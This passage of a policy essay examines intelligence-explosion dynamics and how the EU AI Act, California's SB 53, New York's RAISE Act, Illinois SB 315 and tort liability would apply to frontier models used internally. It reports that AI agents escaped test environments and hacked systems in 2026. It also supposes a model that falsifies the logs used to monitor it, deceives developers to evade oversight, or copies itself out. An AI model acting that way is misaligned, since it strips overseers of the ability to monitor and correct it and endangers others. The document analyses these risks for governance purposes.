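Whether doublings would shorten at all depends on *r*, and the evidence about *r* is weak. The research group Epoch estimated it by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. For image recognition, its central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. It estimated 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for allocating limited resources), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

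Forethought raised these figures to between 1 and 4, because they leave out some kinds of improvement, such as entirely new abilities. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed number of chips. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and a process whose first doubling took six months would complete only two doublings in 39 months. At 2, each doubling would take about 71% as long as the last, and the formula would reach infinity in less than 21 months. A government cannot tell from such an uncertain estimate whether it has time to legislate, but the estimate does suggest that waiting for certainty would be risky.

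Forethought compared the three types of explosion and estimated a chance of about 50% that feedback through software alone would accelerate progress. Its estimate was about 75% if AI also designed better chips, and about 90% if AI and robots built the chip factories as well. These figures deliberately ignore regulation and conflict, so they describe what might happen if nobody intervened and are not evidence that intervention would fail.

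The main objection to the model is that a shortage of chips might slow the research. AI software improved quickly during decades when computing power also grew quickly, and that growth may explain most of the improvement. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people use now might spend most of their time waiting for results. If computing power stopped growing, good ideas could also run out sooner, because in the past each increase let researchers try algorithms that had been impractical.

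Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. It also argues that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment began, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little computation, such as better instructions for an existing model. Forethought concedes that relying on these workarounds might slow progress considerably, and it regards the question as open.

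It matters to lawmakers whether automated research needs huge experiments, because chips are easy to count. If it does, a government that controls the chips can control the speed of the research. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that limits on electrical power can rule out runaway growth in their model, though the paper is purely theoretical. If automated researchers can make large gains with few chips, rules based on computing power soon become outdated. After four doublings in training efficiency, a developer could train an equally capable model with a sixteenth of the computation and stay well below a threshold meant to catch it. Inspectors would then need access to the developer to learn what the models could do and how the research was going.

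### Signs of acceleration in 2026

A feedback loop can exist without being strong enough to accelerate by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (15 September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to measure whether the current loop is strong enough. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

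Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point gained on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

By this measure, AI was not yet the main cause of any acceleration in AI progress, so the singularity had not started in the sense used here. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that the data and the model are very uncertain. They also find ample evidence that the return has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

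AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, but the company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Even if AI did a quarter of the work instantly, and the rest took as long as before, a project would take three quarters as long, making the company only a third faster. To double its speed this way, the company would have to automate half of the work.

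By the same arithmetic, automating 90% of the work would make the company ten times as fast, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times as fast, unless a shortage of chips or something else held it back. Most of the acceleration would therefore come as the last of the work was automated. If a law took effect once AI did half of the research, progress would be only twice as fast by then. At a threshold of 95%, it would already be twenty times as fast, and the authorities would have little time to respond.

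Better measurements would help, but they could not settle whether growth will eventually become infinite, because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this depends on the whole future course of growth and not on any limited period. Monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30% and continue in this pattern forever without ever reaching infinity, even though it looks like the beginning of a blow-up. The paper suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research budgets between people and computation, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Much of this information is now available only inside the companies.

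### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked for frontier developers, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profit organisations.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it makes other risks worse, and in 17 interviews researchers feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was. Those at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's lack of judgement about which ideas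 are worth pursuing. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

The interviews also covered whether developers would sell models that could do AI research. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. But in the detailed results, 20 gave a clear answer, of whom half expected developers to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The most common reason for keeping models internal, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling them would help competitors. Researchers in ten interviews mentioned that chips are scarce. One former employee of a frontier developer suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a developer might earn more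 by using the model than by renting it out.

The researchers agreed less about what governments should do. They were split on "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A precise threshold, such as a particular test score, may have little to do with the actual danger, while a vague one is hard to enforce. Another former employee called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far AI research had been automated.

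The reasons people gave in these interviews are more useful than the percentages, which don't come from a representative sample of the profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through personal contacts and by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms. Those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. One researcher developed the categories alone, and an AI system, Claude, sorted many of the answers into them. The interviews also took place before the advances of 2026.

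### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this whole debate focuses on the wrong place to control AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which nobody treats as a separate species. They accept that AI will have large effects but argue that these will come through adoption, which is slow.

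*AI as Normal Technology* separates three processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion is how people and organisations start using the products and adapt to them. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate this with programming. Language models are an invention, and a code editor that includes one is a product. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and it could eventually lead to highly personalised software.

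AI research and adoption move at different speeds. A laboratory may need months to improve a method, but a hospital that wants to use it has to find a suitable product, test it, train its staff, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do. Similarly, electric motors were available for decades before most factories gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods planned around steam engines.

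The same reasoning makes Narayanan and Kapoor sceptical of test scores. A model that passes a law exam has shown progress in methods, but a lawyer's work differs from answering exam questions, so a sudden jump in scores need not cause a sudden change in the economy. *AI as Normal Technology* also calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", so Narayanan and Kapoor do not plan for the moment it arrives. They would rather reduce uncertainty about what AI is doing and make society resilient to accidents and misuse, whatever their source.

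If they are right, 39 months is fast enough for a law. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI governance, summarises it as concluding that effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions can keep humans in control. Denmark could then rely more on adapting the regulation it already has, according to the course page. Deployment would be the natural place for control, because AI could affect patients, borrowers or voters only after somebody decided to use it, and a law can regulate that decision.

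This is a good argument about hospitals and banks, and parts of it hold even if AI research accelerates sharply. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy, and think it possible that only the narrow ones would accelerate. An AI system could become very good at designing training runs without getting any better at running a hospital. Even if it were very good at both, a hospital would have to be willing to use it.

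### A developer as its own customer

Automated AI research doesn't depend on cautious outside buyers adopting it. The company that invents the method also turns it into a tool and uses it, so invention, innovation and diffusion can all happen within one company. Forethought expects software research at AI developers to be among the first work that AI automates, because developers know their own working methods, can generate the data they need to train AI on them, and find out quickly whether a change has worked. AI was doing a quarter of Anthropic's research and development less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor describe diffusion taking decades in safety-critical fields.

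A defender of the essay could answer that a model affects nobody while it stays inside the company. That is true of the benefits, since a new cancer drug has to go through trials and reach patients before it saves anyone, but it is less true of the dangers. A system that broke into other organisations' computers would affect them even though they had never chosen to use it, and a company or government with far better AI than everyone else could gain power without selling anything. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help in such cases, because a well-protected network is harder for any intruder to enter. But rules about who may use AI, and for what, would not prevent such an attack.

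Slow adoption also does not slow the research itself, so regulators could fall further behind than they realise. Suppose a company releases one model a year. If it builds two generations a year, the public sees every second one, but if it builds twelve, the public sees only every twelfth. The jump between releases becomes much larger even though the release schedule has not changed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that such jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A regulator who examines only released products might approve one model and next see one that is twelve generations better.

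Rules on external release could still influence the research through money. Training and running AI models is very expensive, and in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, the researchers expected financial pressure to push companies towards public release. One startup founder said the developers needed to raise another $20 billion every year and had to show investors that revenue was growing. Cunningham and colleagues model a similar link, in which higher economic output pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve AI. A law that made external release slower or more expensive would reduce this income, but it would also free chips that a developer had been using to serve customers, and those chips could be used for research.

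## Laws in force: the EU AI Act and the US state statutes

Product law usually applies when a product is supplied to a customer, so it may not cover a developer that keeps its best model for its own research. The European Union's AI Act is largely product law, though some of its provisions may apply more broadly. California and Illinois have passed statutes that expressly mention a developer's own use of its models, and New York has a similar law. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

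### When a model reaches the market

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system combines a model with other software, such as a chat window or tools for running code. The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A developer must follow these rules once it places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

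According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, a developer places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. This applies even if the model is supplied for free. A company that offers a free chatbot to the public in Portugal has therefore placed the model behind it on the market. Finishing a model's training doesn't by itself place it on the market.

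Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that figure in about 29 days. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation but has equivalent abilities.

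Under Article 52, the developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer's other main duties, listed in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, are to test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The risks the developer must consider include loss of control.

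These duties would be useful during an intelligence explosion. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before the developer puts a model on the market or into service, so nobody needs the EU's permission to train a model, however large. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that the limits of the exclusion are unclear. It might cover everything from the first small experiments to the last adjustments after the main training run, or only some of this work.

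### A model that never leaves the company

The exclusion ends when the developer puts a system into service, and the Act's definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo's main argument for applying the Act to internal deployment starts from this definition:

1. A model needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code before it can do much research, so the developer builds it into a system.
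2. When staff in the EU start to use this system, the developer has put it into service.
3. Under Recital 97 of the Act, a developer that builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, although no customer has ever used the model.

Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" (quoted from the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Commission interprets the exemption the same way in its questions and answers. Pistillo adds that the Commission's later guidelines list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a general-purpose model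 on the market. On this view, a frontier model that helps build its successor is not exempt.

One argument against this reading is that few people would say a company had put a model on the market by letting its own engineers use it. The Act also applies to *systems* that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but to *models* only when a provider places them on the market. Lawmakers may have left out "puts into service" for models on purpose. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Finally, the sentence about systemic risk is in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals cannot override them.

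The exclusion in the definition does not settle the dispute, because "before" depends on when a model reaches the market. If connecting a model to tools for a developer's staff places it on the market, the research they then do with it comes afterwards, so the exclusion would not cover it. Pistillo also finds it odd that, on the narrow reading, the Act would apply to a weak, specialised system that a company used internally but not to the company's most powerful general model. He still regards the question as open.

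Developers could also appeal to Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model trained only to do AI research seems to fit this description. Pistillo thinks it does not fit if the research is meant to lead to a product, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To draw the line, he borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which relaxes some rules for scientific research that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. That law counts scaling up a factory process as product-oriented research. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific research, while making a company's chips train its next model more efficiently would be product-oriented research.

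Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is clearly scientific, although it is much larger than a laboratory. Scientific research is also a broad concept in EU data protection law, covering technological development and privately funded work. If a court applied that concept to the AI Act, a company devoted entirely to automated AI research might stay outside the Act until it released something.

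Each of Pistillo's arguments requires some connection with the EU. It is enough for engineers in Dublin to use the system, or for staff there to use research results that it produced in California. A developer could therefore avoid the Act more easily by withholding both the system and its results from European staff.

A Commission official has taken a position between the two readings. After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in 2026, some lawyers argued that the Act did not apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official, who accepted that the rules do not apply during the test phase but said they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that view, the Commission could penalise a developer after containment failed but could not inspect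 the containment beforehand. The official was talking about tests, so it is still unclear how the Commission would treat a model that had spent months working as a researcher.

### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

The Code of Practice is a voluntary agreement that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

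That chapter deals with unreleased models more directly than the Act does. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. Pistillo points out that the chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. When signatories report on a model to the AI Office, they must describe how they have used it to develop other models and outline how they intend to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

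An official who read such a report might see a feedback loop coming. But the report is due before the developer places the model on the market, so when it is due for an internal model depends on the same unsettled question. Even when a developer releases a model, officials may hear about it late. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

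Before 2 August 2026, the Commission had no power to enforce these rules. Earlier that year, its officials held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about a model called Mythos without obtaining access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce risks. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

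So far the Commission has mainly requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal requests to 29 August 2026. Some went to leading developers and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had not found any breach or imposed any penalty over the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

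On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the companies had briefed officials about the first incidents before making them public. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report incidents is of limited use when the company has not noticed them.

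The Commission wants to depend less on what companies tell it. It is building secure environments where it can test models itself, and it announced 38 more staff for the AI Office and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The EU has amended the Act to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule.

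### California's rules for internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) largely avoids the European argument about markets. The statute, which the AI law database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), imposes duties on developers that use their models internally. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's figure. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, but most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

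A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must also describe how the company protects unreleased models from theft and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

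Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the Office in writing. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers amended the bill to remove internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft would also have required annual outside audits from 2030.

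Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can count even if nobody gets hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If a model copied itself to an outside server without deceiving or harming anyone, the developer might not have to report it.

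The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The statute gives no official the power to suspend a model, and it provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

If a company promised in its framework to halt a project under certain conditions, breaking that promise would be a violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop the promise on the first day of a project and not tell the public until a month later.

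The revenue test leaves another gap, because a company funded by investors rather than revenue could train the most capable model in the world without being a large developer. It would have to report critical incidents, but not write a framework or send summaries of its internal assessments. Such companies may become more common if developers can earn more by using their models for research than by serving customers.

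Automation could also weaken whistleblower protection. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors, whom legislators removed. If AI systems take over most of the research and much of the monitoring, fewer people will be able to notice a problem and report it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became more like California's law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, and she signed the amendment in March 2026. The final version has the same $500 million revenue test as California's law. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York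 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York's law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A model trained in Texas could therefore fall under it if researchers in Manhattan ran it. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new state office will have the authority to make rules. This could matter a great deal if AI progress accelerated, because an office can usually change a rule faster than a legislature can change a statute. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

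Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risks from internal use, according to the summary in BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*.

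The main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditors examine whether the company follows its framework and review its internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have enough authority. The company then sends a redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The company decides which redactions are necessary to protect, for example, trade secrets and public safety.

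An auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own rules for internal use, which the company would be unlikely to disclose in a summary. But a compliance audit only checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that had promised very little could pass easily.

### Four months in-house

Suppose a Californian developer with annual revenue of $5 billion finishes training a model on 1 January 2028, using 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer has offices in New York, Chicago and Dublin, sells older models in Europe, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. For four months, copies of the new model write code and run experiments for its successor, and no customer uses the new model. Assume that none of the laws has changed by then.

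The developer did not need a permit from any of these governments to train the model. It arguably had to notify the Commission during 2027, within two weeks of learning that the training run would exceed 10^25 operations. If the run took 100 days at a steady pace, the run passed that threshold on the fifth day. A developer that accepts this duty will have told the AI Office about the model long before January, but the Office may have heard nothing from a developer that relies on the exclusion for research before release.

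In January, the company follows its Californian framework and reviews the risks before its staff start using the model extensively. No outsider has to approve the review. Engineers in Dublin then log in, which places the model on the EU market on Pistillo's reading of the AI Act. The AI Office should receive a report that describes the model's use in AI research, and the Commission could ask questions, evaluate the model or, in an extreme case, restrict it. On the narrow reading, the company has no obligations to the Commission yet. If the company refused to cooperate, the Commission might have to defend its interpretation in court before it could do much else.

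On 10 February, staff discover that the model has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it. If this counts as a critical safety incident, the developer must report it to New York by 13 February and to California by 25 February. Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, according to the software company Airia. California's officials can pass the report to the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 does not allow them to switch the model off. The developer also first judges whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and if it decides that it hasn't, California may never receive a report.

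The company's first three-month summary is due in California at the end of March. If there has been no reportable incident, this may be the first time any government learns how risky the company considers its internal use of the model. Only officials who need the information are allowed to see it. The summary could be badly out of date by then. If AI had fully automated the research and software efficiency doubled every month or two, as Forethought roughly estimated, the software would be about three to eight times as efficient as when the company reviewed the risks in January. The company could also have chosen a six-month schedule, in which case the summary would arrive after the successor was finished.

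At the end of April, the successor is ready and the company retires the first model. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so the company never has to publish a transparency report on the retired one. An auditor in Illinois may examine January's decision later in the year. If each generation takes four months, the company could have built three models by the end of December.

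During these four months, California could not use SB 53 to order a stop, and the laws in New York and Illinois also rely on disclosure, reporting and penalties. If the company broke its own framework, California's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.02% of the company's annual revenue. Officials would need other laws, such as those granting emergency powers, to take stronger action.

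If the AI Act applied, the Commission could fine the company up to $150 million and restrict the model. But the restriction would cover the model's availability in the EU, and the company could cut off its Dublin office and continue the same research in California. The Commission's leverage would come from the company's wish to keep selling its other products in Europe. The Commission would also have to move faster than it did in 2026, when it sent its specific questions about the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face about four months after the attack. This whole project takes that long.

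The successor might not count as a frontier model in the three states. If the research had made training sixteen times as efficient, the company could train an equally capable model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, well below the states' threshold and only just above the EU's. It would probably prefer a larger run and a better model, but a company that wanted to avoid the rules could choose the smaller run. With a little more efficiency, the model would fall below the EU's threshold too. The Commission could still designate the model because of its abilities, if it knew the model existed.

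## Liability and fines for a harm that cannot be undone

A developer can use a model in-house for months before some of these statutes require it to tell anyone. Tort law applies more widely, because it lets victims sue the responsible company for damages even if it never sold the model that harmed them. But they can sue only after the harm, and a common objection is that this makes liability useless against a singularity, because if AI escaped human control, no payment could undo the harm and there might be no survivors to sue.

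### What a threat can do in advance

A demolition company that would have to pay for any windows it breaks will use smaller charges near houses. The possibility of having to pay changes its behaviour before the explosion. A penalty can also deter harm that it cannot repair. Sending a drunk driver to prison does not bring back the person he killed, but the prospect of prison stops some people from driving drunk.

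The threat of liability can prevent a catastrophe that no court could undo, because it influences people before they act. If a company's directors expect to lose the company should an unsupervised model go wrong, they have a good reason to test the model before letting it run their research.

The other half of the objection is stronger. A threat deters only people who think someone could carry it out, so the threat of liability already fails to deter directors who believe that no court would survive the catastrophe. It is also weak if the company could pay only a small part of the damage. And it influences only the decisions that people still make. Once AI systems choose the experiments, fear of bankruptcy can affect how the directors set up the research and whether they interrupt it, but not the thousands of choices the systems make in between.

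### Companies that cannot pay for what they destroy

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they cannot pay all the damages that a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell explained that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. In his example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, even when the risk to others outweighs the benefits. It may also spend too little on making the plant safe.

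In the simplest version of his model, a company spends *x* on precautions, the chance of an accident is *p(x)*, and an accident causes harm *L*. Society does best if the company minimises *x + p(x)L*. But a company whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* will minimise *x + p(x)y*. Reducing the chance of an accident saves the company less than it saves society, so the company spends less on precautions, or nothing if *y* is small enough.

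For advanced AI, the gap between *y* and *L* could be enormous. A developer might have assets of $1 trillion and annual sales of $50 billion, and its next project might have a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, close to a year of the world's economic output. The table compares the expected harm with the penalties the developer might expect, including a fine of 3% of annual sales like the one in the EU's AI Act.

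| | Expected cost | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to society | $1 trillion | 100% |
| Damages, if courts could always collect | $10 billion | 1% |
| Damages, if half of such catastrophes left no working court | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| Damages, if no court could ever collect | $0 | 0% |
| Fine for breaking a safety rule, if certain | $1.5 billion | 0.15% |
| The same fine, if it came only after the catastrophe | $15 million | 0.0015% |

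Even the second row overstates what the law could recover from a developer. Much of a developer's market value comes from expected future profits, and few investors would pay for those after a catastrophe.

If the developer expected to earn $50 billion from the project, it would still come out $40 billion ahead after expected damages, while society would lose $950 billion on average. The developer would also skip some very worthwhile precautions. A precaution that cost $8 billion and halved the risk would prevent $500 billion of expected harm, but it would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $5 billion. Even if the developer were sure to be fined $1.5 billion for skipping the precaution, skipping it would still cost less than taking it.

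The figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that this can give a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive, because taking enough care removes all its liability. The developer would pay for the $8 billion precaution if a court would count it as reasonable care, because taking it would save the full $10 billion. A $20 billion precaution would still be too expensive for the developer, though it would be just as good for society if it halved the risk. Under the negligence rule, the court must also decide what care is reasonable, which is hard for a technology that changes every few months.

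A fine has an advantage over damages because a regulator can impose it for a breach that has hurt nobody, which makes the threat much more likely to be carried out. If a fine of $1.5 billion were certain, the developer would keep records, run tests and report incidents as long as these cost less than the fine, but it would not give up a project worth $50 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay a copyright settlement of $1.5 billion from its own funds, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), so a frontier developer can survive a bill of this size.

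Directors have an incentive to avoid a catastrophe that would kill everyone, regardless of the law, because they would die too. But this incentive is too weak, for much the same reason that damages are. A director who accepts a small risk to his own life in return for a fortune imposes the same risk on billions of people who get none of the money. He may also think that a rival will build the system anyway, so that holding back would hardly make him safer.

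Even if courts survived, their judgments could come too late. If a lawsuit took three years and a new generation of models took four months, the developer would have built nine more generations by the time of the judgment. A company with far better AI than the government has might also be able to ignore the judgment.

### Making small accidents pay for large ones

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to charge developers for catastrophes before they happen. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he identifies two weaknesses in American law. First, victims usually have to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, a decision not to build the system doesn't count as a precaution. Second, most of the expected harm comes from disasters after which nobody could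 collect full damages.

Weil proposes strict liability as an answer to the problem of proof. American courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour has to pay even if he took reasonable precautions. Courts could treat the training and use of unpredictable AI systems the same way, or state legislatures could require them to.

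Weil would use punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation, to deal with disasters that nobody could pay for. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's network and does $100 million of damage to a hospital's computers. If the same fault could have led to a catastrophe, the court would make the company pay for that risk too. Developers would then have a financial reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe while the courts were still working.

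Suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. If it also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident for the same reason, punitive damages of $10 billion for that accident would make the developer bear the whole expected harm. A company with $1 trillion could pay this. But if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, as in the table, the punitive damages would have to be $10 trillion, ten times what the company owns. Punitive damages can make this company bear the full expected harm of a $100 trillion catastrophe only if smaller accidents are at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe.

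Punitive damages can still help when they fall short of the full amount. For a developer worth $1 trillion, a 10% chance of losing the whole company is an expected loss of $100 billion, compared with $10 billion under ordinary damages. A $20 billion precaution that halved the risk of both the smaller accident and the catastrophe would then reduce the developer's expected loss by about $50 billion.

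Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with how dangerous their systems could be. A company could train or deploy a system only after persuading an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford. The insurer would be a more cautious decision-maker, which matters if the company's directors underestimate the risk or don't expect any small accidents. A company that never has to pay for the harm it causes has little to insure against, so insurance depends on liability too, as Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out to advisers in California in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

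This would need legislation or a large shift by the courts. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that might have happened but didn't. He adds that courts cannot announce a policy in advance, so in a hard takeoff developers would have no time to learn from early cases what to expect. Legislators would have to set those expectations beforehand by statute.

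### Proof, near misses and the price of insurance

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they must still prove that its system caused the harm. Weil expects many AI harms to be traceable to a particular system. That may be true of a chatbot that gives bad advice, but tracing the harm will be harder if an agent has concealed what it did or someone else has altered a published model.

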